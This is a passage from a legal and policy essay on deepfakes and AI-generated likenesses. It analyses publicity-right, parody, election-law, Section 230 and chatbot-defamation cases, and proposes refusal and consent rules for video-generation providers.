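That relationship has to exist, though. Preminger and Kugler cite a 2009 ruling against the publisher of *Hustler*, which had printed old nude photographs of Nancy Benoit after her husband, a professional wrestler, murdered her. The murder was news, but the photographs had little to do with it. In *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court also held that a tabloid could not use the news exception for a story about Clint Eastwood's love life if it had knowingly made the story up and presented it as true. A website that profits from an invented "leak" about the mayor would lose the exception for the same reason, but a broadcaster that re-enacts a proven bribe and discloses the re-enactment would not lose it on that ground.

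Drama gets more freedom to invent. *Feud: Bette and Joan*, a 2017 television series about Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, had Catherine Zeta-Jones play their friend Olivia de Havilland, who was still alive and had not given permission. The character gave an interview that never took place and called her sister a "bitch". In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), a California appeals court threw out de Havilland's publicity and false light claims, saying that the subject of a drama "does not own history". The court reasoned that viewers know such series include invented conversations, so writing fiction about a real person is not in itself actual malice.

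*Sarver v. Chartier* (2016) extended similar protection to a film about someone who had never sought fame. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb disposal expert, said the hero of *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The federal appeals court that had ruled for Keller rejected his claim. Unlike Zacchini with his cannonball act, Sarver had not built a marketable performance that the film took from him, and a war is a matter of public concern. The protection is less certain in New York, where an appeals court in 2017 let Christopher Porco, convicted of murdering his father, pursue a claim that a television film about him was substantially fictitious.

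Actors played the parts in all these dramas, and nobody mistook Zeta-Jones for de Havilland. A generated version would appear to show de Havilland herself speaking the invented lines. Preminger and Kugler argue that the law should treat the two differently. They say a replica can replace a performer in the market and can also "hijack" the record of how the person has behaved, for example by showing Taylor Swift selling rifles. They would require permission for many expressive uses of replicas that the law has allowed when an actor plays the person.

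Their case for requiring consent is strong when a studio wants a star's performance without paying for it. It is much weaker when a documentary depicts a corrupt mayor, who would never agree. The documentary exclusion in the NO FAKES bill handles such films better because it depends on whether viewers are misled. Goodyear, in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, would restore the likeness right's original concern with dignity and extend the right to noncommercial deepfakes. Courts would then weigh the value of the speech against the degree of harm and the maker's intent, which only a court could do.

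### Parody that nobody believes

The leading case on parody began with a fake advertisement that *Hustler* printed in 1983. It imitated a Campari campaign in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking the liqueur. The parody paired a photograph of the evangelist Jerry Falwell with an invented interview in which he described drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. Small type at the bottom read "ad parody — not to be taken seriously".

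In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a $200,000 award to Falwell for emotional distress caused by a parody. The jury had rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the parody as describing actual facts. The Court held that a public figure can't recover for distress caused by a parody without proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell's lawyers had argued that outrageous parodies should not be protected, but the Court thought jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes and views. It also thought political cartoonists had always depended on being unfair.

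The decision rests on the jury's finding that readers were not fooled, so it does not protect everything labeled parody. A realistic video can make that finding harder to reach.

But a convincing picture doesn't necessarily make viewers believe the story. *Hustler* used a genuine photograph of Falwell and copied the layout of a real ad campaign, but the interview was still too absurd to believe. A clip of a mayor accepting an envelope implies bribery even if the hands look slightly wrong, while a flawless clip of the mayor riding a dragon over the town hall implies no wrongdoing. For parody, a refusal policy should give the plausibility of the scene at least as much weight as the quality of the image, because photorealism matters most when the scene could have happened.

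Parody also tends to work by briefly fooling the audience. The satirical newspaper *The Onion* made this point to the Supreme Court in 2022, in support of a man whom police in Parma, Ohio, had arrested for running a fake version of their Facebook page. It argued that a warning at the top ruins a joke that readers are supposed to work out for themselves. Judges reviewing election deepfake laws have had to decide whether a state can require such a warning.

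### Why most of the election deepfake laws failed

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and he cited this one when he signed AB 2839 that September. Legislators had introduced the bill months earlier, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) noted. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

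AB 2839 covered realistic fake audio and video that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Kohls's lawyers say the disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted the interest. Deepfakes can mislead voters, and he mentioned the 2024 robocalls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that told people in New Hampshire not to vote. The means failed for several reasons:

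- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one.
- It applied to speech that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas defamation and fraud require more than that.
- It let people sue who had suffered nothing themselves, so that almost anyone could act as what Mendez called a "censorship czar".
- California had narrower options, such as banning false statements about when, where or how to vote, or letting only injured candidates sue.

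Mendez also thought that fact-checking and crowdsourced notes might correct fakes without suppressing them. California's expert had warned that deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to counter. That warning deserves more weight than it received, at least for a clip posted the night before a vote. Kohls's lawyers quote the ruling as finding that the satire label would "kill the joke". They say the judge also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

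The companion law, AB 2655, applied to platforms. Mendez had ruled against it earlier the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez relied on Section 230, so the ruling gives little guidance on which deepfakes a state may ban. California appealed in September 2025. In their March 2026 brief, the challengers defended the ruling and also raised First Amendment objections.

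| Law | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result; satire needed a set disclaimer | Struck down in August 2025 as too broad and too vague |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms had to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election | Struck down in August 2025 under Section 230; California appealed |
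| Minnesota section 609.771 | No deepfakes distributed to influence an election in the period before it | Still in force, for procedural reasons |
| Hawaii Act 191 | No reckless distribution of deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Struck down in January 2026 for discriminating by content and speaker |
| Montana SB 25 | A disclaimer on AI advertisements meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters, within 60 days of an election | Blocked in September 2026, but only for the people who sued |

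Minnesota's law, which carries criminal penalties, remains in force without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state representative, challenged it. The trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of his own, because nobody would reasonably take his labelled parodies for real. Franson had standing, but she waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, and an appeals court held in February 2026 that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

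X Corp. brought its own suit over the Minnesota law. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold while the Kohls appeal was pending but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That claim stalled in December 2025, when the judge found that X had shown no injury and was unlikely to spread deepfakes with the recklessness that the law punishes, according to FindLaw. X amended its complaint, and the state has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

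A court struck down Hawaii's law in a suit by the satirical site The Babylon Bee, which had also joined the California case. The law made it a crime to distribute deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people vote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Nearly all political speech is meant to change how people vote. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satirical commentary.

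Montana's law required only a label, but a judge still found that it probably violated the First Amendment. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent out mailers with photographs of three candidates that his group had altered to add pride flags and pronoun buttons. All three candidates complained. The state's regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and needed no disclaimer, KTVQ (2026) reported. Bartel's lawyer pointed out that this decision covered only the three past complaints, not future mailers. Despite the regulator's decision, the judge ruled on the law and found that it restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

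A voter who received one of those mailers could easily have believed the candidate had posed with the flag. The regulator's word "satire" described the sender's intention more than the reader's likely impression, but *Falwell* depends on the impression. Officials sorting satire from deception during a campaign will often face pictures like these.

The rulings most firmly support a provider's refusal to make a clip, presented as real, of an election official announcing the wrong polling date. Few would contest that refusal, since the clip misstates a checkable fact and can keep people from voting. Mendez said a state could probably prohibit that kind of falsehood. The rulings give the least support to refusing a clip that insults a candidate.

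### The judge in a Nazi uniform

In May 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, sentenced the private equity executive Michael Castillero to 11 years in prison for fraud. The same day, someone posted an AI video on X that showed Furman in Nazi dress, invoking power vested in him by Barack Obama and announcing "I sentence you to prison for being a Republican." ABA Journal's *AI video mocks federal judge who is leading efforts to combat deepfakes* notes that Furman chairs the committee drafting federal evidence rules on AI. He is also Jewish, and had faced a wave of online attacks after halting the deportation of a Palestinian activist, according to The Forward's *Trump allies target Jewish judge*.

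The video has a strong claim to protection. A judge who sends people to prison exercises government power, and accusing one of political sentencing is ordinary criticism, even when it is unfounded. No American judge sits in a Nazi uniform or cites Obama as the source of his authority, so few viewers would think they were watching a recording. Nothing was for sale, and New York does not recognise false light claims. The costume is cruel, but that makes no legal difference, because the Supreme Court refused in *Falwell* to let juries punish speech for being outrageous.

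The argument on the other side is that someone who sees that the uniform is fake may still believe Castillero went to prison for his politics, when he was convicted of fraud. A still from the clip could also circulate without the absurd speech. And judges have reason to worry about videos that make them targets. The 19th (2025) described an AI video in the style of the game *Grand Theft Auto* in which a masked man attacks a judge with a hatchet and shoots her, while a voice addresses her by name. Nobody could have taken the animation for a real event. It was harmful because it was menacing, and the First Amendment does not protect true threats.

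The Furman video contains no threat, and the law probably protects it. The claim about Castillero's politics is an opinion about a judge's motives, and anyone can check it against the public record of the conviction. A provider that still refuses to put Nazi uniforms on real people should describe the rule as a choice about what it wants to produce, because the rule does little to prevent deception. A filter for extremist symbols would allow a video of Furman in his usual robe, in an ordinary courtroom, saying the same sentence without the reference to Obama, even though viewers are far more likely to believe that version.

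### The mayor in a comedy sketch

Most of the tests favour the comedian's labelled clip. The mayor's honesty is a matter of public concern, so exceptions for news and public affairs help in California and New York. A comedian who charges for the show is selling comedy, and under *De Havilland*, profiting from fiction about a real person does not by itself create a need for permission. Transformative use is harder to show, since the generator has copied the mayor's face exactly. The face is raw material if the ten seconds are part of a longer sketch with a script and a point, but if the comedian prints a frame on T-shirts, the case starts to resemble Saderup's.

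The weak point is parody. In *Falwell*, the text was so absurd that a reader who missed the small type would still have understood that it was a joke. The bribe scene contains nothing absurd, so only the label marks it as a joke, and strangers can crop the label out. The comedian could make the joke part of the picture by having the mayor stagger off under a sack marked with a dollar sign, or give the builder a receipt for "one bribe". The mayor would still be recognisable and still be accused of greed, but the clip would not pass for leaked footage even if cropped. The comedian would, however, lose the deadpan tone that some satire depends on.

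### Should private rules follow constitutional ones?

None of these decisions requires a provider to generate anything. The First Amendment restricts governments, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court also treated a platform's decisions about which posts to show as protected expression. Whether a generator's refusals count as protected expression is unsettled.

A provider has good reasons to ignore the constitutional standards. Courts set them high because a state can fine or jail a speaker everywhere in its territory, but a comedian whom one company refuses can hire a lookalike, draw a cartoon or use another generator. The provider also makes the picture itself, so it may decline a lawful request, just as a newspaper cartoonist may decline to draw a cartoon that anyone could lawfully publish. Finally, Mendez struck down AB 2839 partly because victims can sue for defamation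 and others can post corrections. Those remedies start after publication, whereas a provider can stop a plausible bribe scene before anyone sees it.

A company rule against videos that "harm" politicians would repeat the one-sidedness of AB 2839 by refusing the bribe sketch while allowing an equally false clip of the mayor pulling a child from a river. Incumbents would benefit most. Vague rules also invite pressure from officials. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech on their behalf, but a call from the mayor's office can be effective without being coercive. A provider can answer such a call by pointing to a published rule that treats all politicians alike. Reason (2025) noted that Newsom was using AI satire against his opponents a year after he signed the California ban, which suggests that politicians may want such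 a rule themselves.

Providers can adopt the distinctions without the burden of proof. A company should not have to show a compelling interest and a lack of alternatives before it refuses to generate a realistic scene of a named mayor taking cash. It should apply the same rule to every party and to flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, and ask whether viewers would believe the scene before asking whether the subject would hate it. A provider that does this will have to allow some vicious material, including the video of Judge Furman, unless its other rules ban Nazi uniforms.

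## Working out who answers for a video

The mayor has a strong claim against whoever posted the bribe clip as leaked footage, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The provider and the host are easier to find. Whether either is liable depends on who published the clip, who was at fault and, in a likeness case, who gained from using the mayor's face.

| | Publication | Fault | Gain |
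|---|---|---|---|
| User | Posted the clip and wrote the caption | Knew that the meeting never took place | Perhaps followers, often no money |
| Provider | Made the footage and delivered it to the user, but did not choose the audience | Knew the footage was synthetic, but usually not how the user would present it | A subscription or a fee for the clip |
| Host | Showed the clip to the public | Usually knew nothing until someone complained | Advertising sold around the clip |

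The companies probably earn more from the clip than the user does, but a company can earn money from advertising beside a person's likeness without using the likeness itself. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a country rapper complained that Facebook sold advertising beside pages that attacked him. A California appeals court held that Facebook had not used his identity.

### Section 230 and material contribution

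Congress passed Section 230, the law that can protect people who reshare a defamatory post, in response to court rulings that made it seem safer for online services not to moderate at all. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a message on its bulletin board, partly because Prodigy screened posts for offensive language. CompuServe, which did no screening, had won a similar case in 1991.

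Congress removed that penalty in 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material. One video can therefore have several content providers, and a company that helped develop it can't use the immunity for that video.

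The leading case on when a website loses Section 230 immunity by helping to create unlawful content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230 did not protect this part of the site, because the company had materially contributed to the alleged housing discrimination. The company was still immune for what users wrote in a blank "Additional Comments" box, including discriminatory demands, because it had not asked for them.

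Under this test, a host loses its immunity only if its help contributes to what makes the material unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling doesn't count. The court gave the example of an editor who creates a libel by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting. A host that loses immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com did so in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to people choosing a roommate.

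### Author or instrument

A video generator looks like an author because it supplies nearly everything on the screen. The user types one sentence, and the model produces the mayor's expression, the builder's hands and the light in the room. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that Section 230 would not cover AI output that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. Reason similarly treats a chatbot as the speaker of its own answers. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build their sentences from words they have met before and are still liable for libel, in response to the objection that a model only rearranges what it learned from other people.

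On the other view, the generator is the user's tool, like a camera or a word processor. The user chose the mayor, the builder and the envelope, and a general-purpose prompt box resembles the blank comment box on Roommates.com. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* argues for immunity but acknowledges that trial courts have reached different conclusions. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* suggests that immunity may depend on the prompt, the training data and how neutrally the model turns them into output.

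The argument that the model is only the user's instrument works better as a defence on fault than as a claim to immunity. The words "in whole or in part" don't require the provider to be the main author. Although the accusation comes from the user, the model adds the realism that makes a rumour look like evidence. The argument is more convincing when a user uploads a finished clip and asks only for a sharper picture.

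Two rulings that Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, issued on 24 March 2026 show when Section 230 may protect a platform. Both concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that used their likenesses in fake endorsements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen to use the likenesses, and Meta's distribution tools were neutral.

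The *Bouck* investors still lost. In June, Seeborg held that if Meta had helped make the false statements, their suit was about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. That statute wouldn't bar a mayor's defamation suit. One trial judge's reading of a complaint doesn't bind other courts, but it fits a trend that Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes, in which judges have become less willing to grant immunity in generative AI cases before hearing evidence.

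A provider should therefore plan as if it had no immunity. A host keeps its protection for videos that users upload, but it takes on the provider's risk when it adds a button that animates photographs, as X did by building Grok into its replies. But a host does not lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate, according to Crowell & Moring's account of the holding in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another ruling from the same federal district.

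### Likeness claims against hosts

Section 230 leaves "any law pertaining to intellectual property" unaffected. Appeals courts disagree about whether that phrase includes the right of publicity, which comes from state law.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites using its images. The appeals court that later decided *Roommates.com* read the exception as covering only federal intellectual property law. It reasoned that state laws vary widely and that a national website would otherwise have to follow the strictest of them.

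Karen Hepp, a television news presenter in Philadelphia, persuaded a different appeals court to read the words more literally. A shop's security camera had photographed her without her knowledge, and the picture appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the court held 2–1 that a state law can pertain to intellectual property too, so Section 230 did not block her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. The court called its holding narrow and did not decide whether Facebook had violated the statute.

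If the camera company's advertisement ran on a large social network, the network could have the mayor's publicity claim dismissed under Section 230 in San Francisco. In Philadelphia, it would have to argue that it had not used the mayor's identity, or that a local politician's face has no commercial value. A defamation claim against the network over the leaked-footage post would fail in both cities, because defamation is not an intellectual property claim. A host can't choose where people will sue, so it is safer to treat a complaint that an advertisement uses someone's face as if *Hepp* applied everywhere.

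### Defamation by chatbot

The fullest American ruling on a provider's fault is still *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia case over ChatGPT's false embezzlement story. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, according to Ballard Spahr's *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024). In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, each sufficient on its own.

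The first reason was that a reasonable person in the position of Fred Riehl, the journalist who received the answer, would not have taken it as fact. He had received general warnings and ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the document he linked to, and he had other material that contradicted the answer. The second was that Walters had not shown fault. OpenAI's expert described the company's work to reduce errors, and Walters offered no evidence that a careful developer would have done more. OpenAI's knowledge that its model sometimes produces false information did not amount to actual malice. Finally, Walters had suffered no loss, since Riehl did not believe the answer and never published it. Walters also had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

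In his suit against Google, the activist and film-maker Robby Starbuck alleges that he began complaining about its Bard chatbot in December 2023 and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He lists 22 false statements that Google's tools made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of rape and an invented conviction for violating a restraining order. His separate suit against Meta produced no ruling because he settled it in August 2025. He later advised Meta on AI bias.

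Google asked the court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*, arguing that nobody had identified who received the statements, that warnings accompanied its AI's answers, and that Starbuck had not shown actual malice. It did not rely on Section 230. Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, denied the motion in July. At this stage, Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, and nothing before the court established which warnings users had seen. Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck says he alerted Google before it produced the disputed statements. Starbuck must eventually prove that the people responsible for the output had the required state of mind, which is difficult when a large team builds and maintains a product.

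Starbuck has a second theory, which Adams called "sensational" but allowed to proceed. He says that Google's AI generated a confession that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, asks what happens when a chatbot "rats out its maker". Probably little will happen unless other evidence supports the confession, since a model that can invent a criminal record could have invented the confession too. The letters are better evidence because Google's staff can testify about who read them and what they did next.

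James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar argument in a defamation suit against Google in Illinois. He says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included a claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, treating the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that Google privately apologised in 2025 and that its AI was still generating false claims about him in late September 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

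Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has better evidence of loss. It noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales, but no government had ever sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company sued Google in state court in March 2025. No decision on the merits has been widely reported. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private business, it may need to prove only negligence, an easier standard than Starbuck and Keene face.

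A court in Munich has ruled against Google over AI Overviews that connected companies to an alleged fraud. According to Connor's report for the German broadcaster DW, the court rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges regarded the summary as a statement in its own right. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that the companies sent a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned much the same answer. Google said it would appeal.

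### From invented text to requested footage

Unlike Riehl, who asked ChatGPT an honest question and received a false answer, the user who requests the bribe clip knowingly asks for a falsehood. The clip does the mayor little harm until that user shows it to other people. The provider can therefore argue that it was not at fault because, although it knew the footage was synthetic, it had no idea anyone would present it as real. That argument is weaker if the prompt asked for something that would "pass as a leak".

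The chatbot cases are a closer match when the model adds something that nobody requested. For example, a local newspaper might upload a real photograph of the mayor greeting the builder and ask a generator to animate it. If the model adds an envelope passing between them and an editor posts the video without noticing, the newspaper may have been careless, but the model added the accusation, just as the imaginary editor in *Roommates.com* created a libel by deleting "not". Neither Section 230 nor the instrument argument would help the provider much. A provider can reduce this risk by testing whether its model adds weapons, cash or nudity to ordinary photographs.

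It is also harder for a company to act on a notice that something is false when the output is video. Keene could tell Google that a particular claim about him was false, and Google could check its later answers for that claim. A mayor who complains about a clip of a builder handing over money has identified only one file, and the next user may ask for a version with a different office and a briefcase. But if the mayor writes, "I have never taken money from this builder," that describes the accusation well enough for a filter to look for other versions of it.

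### Musicians against Suno

The same questions arise in likeness cases against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. Elvis Presley's estate sued it in 2026. On 31 August that year, singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts. Their complaint, *Isbell v. Suno* (2026), relies on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states and on Illinois's biometric privacy law. As FindLaw notes, the musicians don't claim to own a genre or say that Suno copied a particular recording.

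The musicians anticipate both the instrument argument and a Section 230 defense by saying their case is about Suno's own conduct, "not any act by a user". They allege that Suno built a product in which a musician's name works like an index entry. When someone typed only "Ed Calle", the name of a Florida saxophonist and plaintiff, Suno produced two Latin jazz songs, with a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. The musicians also say Suno profits directly, because it sells subscriptions and encourages paid marketing partners to advertise what users can get by typing the names.

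Suno will probably reply that a style is not an identity. A saxophone and palm trees suggest Florida jazz more than they suggest Calle, and the musicians accept in their complaint that the songs may not be as good as their own. On that point, the claim resembles Vanna White's over the robot, so the result may depend on which state's law applies. The typed name helps the musicians because it shows whom the user had in mind, but a listener who hears only the song doesn't see the prompt. A photorealistic video of the mayor doesn't have this problem because the face identifies the mayor. If a court accepts the theory that the product itself exploits identities, video providers will face more legal risk from it than Suno does.

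### Safeguards as care and as knowledge

Suno has said publicly that it built filters to block prompts containing artists' names and that it doesn't use those names as a category of training data. A jury could see the filters as reasonable care. But the musicians' complaint alleges that some names pass with no filter, or with "just the pretext of a filter", and that the company knew exactly what its product could do. According to Complete Music Update (2026), they also object that when the filter works, Suno removes the name and suggests similar styles, which they say shows that it recognised the musician.

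Judge Seeborg drew a comparable inference in *Bouck*. Meta argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the suspicious advertisements. Seeborg called that answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen automated review and could not then claim ignorance. Goldman objects that the judge never explained when a machine's scan counts as a company's knowledge. The objection is serious for video providers, which may scan millions of prompts a day. If every scan counted as knowledge of what it examined, a provider that checked everything would be treated as knowing about every fake it failed to stop, and it could avoid that knowledge by not checking at all.

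This is the Prodigy problem again, but without Section 230 to solve it. A provider could respond by keeping no logs, publishing no complaints address and running no filters. That might work against a mayor, because failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice. It would work badly against the builder, who would usually have to prove only negligence, and a jury could find that a reasonable company would have investigated. The European rules on sexual imagery also penalise missing safeguards directly.

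*Walters* gives some support to the more generous reading. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it to show care, and its awareness that errors remained did not make it reckless. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also gives providers some protection, because a claimant can't use a safeguard added after an injury to prove that the company was negligent before it. The rule has exceptions, and it doesn't cover a filter that was already running and failed. In *Bouck*, Seeborg also refused to treat Meta's published policy against scam advertisements as a contractual promise to block them, so a provider that publishes a refusal policy does not automatically guarantee that its refusals will work.

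A filter mostly shows that a company knew about a general risk, which every video provider already knows about. More damaging evidence would be a letter naming the mayor and the false accusation, followed by months in which the same prompt still worked. Starbuck and Keene both rely on a sequence like that. A provider that received the letter, blocked the scene and recorded why could still lose if someone got around the block by rewording the prompt, but the record would be evidence that it had not ignored the warning.

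## Writing the refusal and consent rules

A provider that wants to show it took care needs a written rule, and software must be able to apply it within seconds. Most of the legal tests reduce to six questions. Their order matters because an early answer can settle the request. For example, a provider can refuse to make a sexual video of a child without asking whether it is satire.

### Six questions in order

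| Question | Outcome | Doctrine behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can viewers recognise a real person? | If not, generate, unless the scene is sexual and anyone in it looks under 18 | Likeness, defamation and replica claims all need an identifiable person |
| 2. Is the content sexual, or is the person a minor? | Refuse sexual content involving a minor; require an adult's own consent to sexual content; require a parent's consent for ordinary scenes with a child | Laws on intimate deepfakes and child abuse imagery |
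| 3. Has the person given verified consent that covers this use? | If so, generate within its terms; if not, refuse for a private person and continue for a public figure | Right of publicity; the lower fault standard when private people sue |
| 4. Does the request put the person in an advertisement? | If so, require consent | Right of publicity |
| 5. Does it show a damaging act as if a camera had recorded it? | If not, generate with a visible label | Defamation and false light |
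| 6. Will a satirical, news or dramatic frame survive reposting? | If so, generate with a visible label; if not, refuse | Protection for parody, news and drama |

The provider should ask the first question about the prompt and again about the finished frames, since a model can produce a famous face from a description. The provider can compare faces with a list of public figures, but checking for everyone else would require a face database of private people, which would create another privacy problem. A simpler rule is to treat any realistic face in an uploaded photograph as a real person's. Each recognisable person in the scene needs a separate answer, so the mayor's consent would not cover the builder.

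The definition of "sexual" has to include edits that undress or sexualise someone without showing nudity, as the Grok episode demonstrated. Many providers will prefer to refuse all sexual content, which the law allows. Where age is uncertain, the provider should assume the person is a minor. A few adults who look young will be refused a lawful video, but that is a small harm. Providers should require more than a parent's word for an advertisement with a child in it, because the NO FAKES bill would require a court to approve the licence.

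The third question is stricter than the law in most US states, which would often allow a harmless clip of a neighbour without the neighbour's permission. But the argument for depicting people without consent depends mostly on public interest in what they do, and the public has little interest in a neighbour's life. The provider also can't tell an affectionate joke from bullying. The rule would block some legitimate work, such as a drama about an obscure soldier, so film-makers need a way to request human review.

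Some requests won't reveal that the clip is for an advertisement, so the provider's terms can also state that users get no right to advertise with a clip made without the subject's consent. This wording avoids the kind of promise that got Lovo into trouble. A campaign advertisement should pass to the next question, since California's likeness statute exempts political campaigns.

The fifth question covers scenes that look real, could have happened, and are likely to disgrace or humiliate the person. For officials and candidates, the provider should treat flattering inventions the same way, so that a staged rescue is judged as strictly as a staged bribe. The question also covers a fake announcement of the wrong polling date. In most of the United States, the provider would make the clip of the mayor's lunch with the builder and label it. In Germany, or under the NO FAKES bill if it passes,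 the provider would usually need the mayor's consent, so it may have to refuse more requests at the third question in some places.

A reviewer can test the frame by imagining the clip without its caption, label or first few seconds. The clip passes if a stranger would still see the joke. The bribe prompt fails as written, and adding a notice in the corner doesn't help because the test ignores labels. It would pass if the builder handed the mayor a receipt for "one bribe".

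A documentary about a proven bribe is a harder case than satire, because it has no joke that would still work if the video were obviously fake. The provider could offer a drawn or animated style, or put a label across the middle of the picture. It could also let a reviewer approve photorealistic reconstructions for news organisations and film-makers who have identified themselves. That favours established outlets over anonymous critics, but an identified outlet can be contacted and can respond to complaints.

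### Checking that consent is real

A consent record should show who agreed, to what use, and until when. Who agreed is usually the hardest to establish. Google's avatar feature has users record their own face and voice, as OpenAI's Sora app did. A live recording is good evidence that someone with that face was in front of the camera, unless a forger submitted a convincing fake selfie made with the kind of video generator the provider sells.

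Having the user read out an unpredictable sentence makes forgery harder, but software that detects forgeries is too weak for the provider to rely on alone. No face scan can prove that a request is genuine, so for a famous face, the provider should confirm the request through a channel the person already controls, such as their agent or official account. For a mayor, one phone call to their office can provide that confirmation.

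A genuine selfie can also be recorded under pressure, for example with an abusive partner standing beside the camera. If a provider allows sexual content at all, it should contact the depicted adult separately from the user requesting the video and ask specifically about sexual content.

Some providers accept a user's word that the people shown have consented. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone in them had agreed. This attestation doesn't prove that they did, but requiring a face scan from every guest in a birthday photograph would stop most people from making the video. OpenAI therefore applied stricter content limits to uploaded photographs than to people who had enrolled themselves, and even stricter limits to pictures of children. This is a sensible compromise as long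 as the limits hold, because a user who lies about consent could make an unwanted birthday video but not a nude one.

Consent can also be too broad. When a studio relies on an old contract for "all digital rights", the provider should still ask the performer to agree to the new use, with an end date. Sora's enrolment feature let people set limits on their consent in advance. They could choose who used their likeness and turn on stricter settings that restricted major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

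Consent rules also need to cover withdrawal. Sora users could revoke access to their likeness at any time, and could see and delete every video featuring them, including other people's unpublished drafts, so they could object before publication. But revocation works only within the provider's own systems. It can't recall a file that someone has already downloaded, and a film company that paid for a scene will reasonably expect to keep it. A workable rule is that withdrawal stops new videos at once and removes casual clips from the provider's own feed, while commercial work follows the contract. The provider should store the consent terms that applied when it made each video, so it can check later whether the video was authorised.

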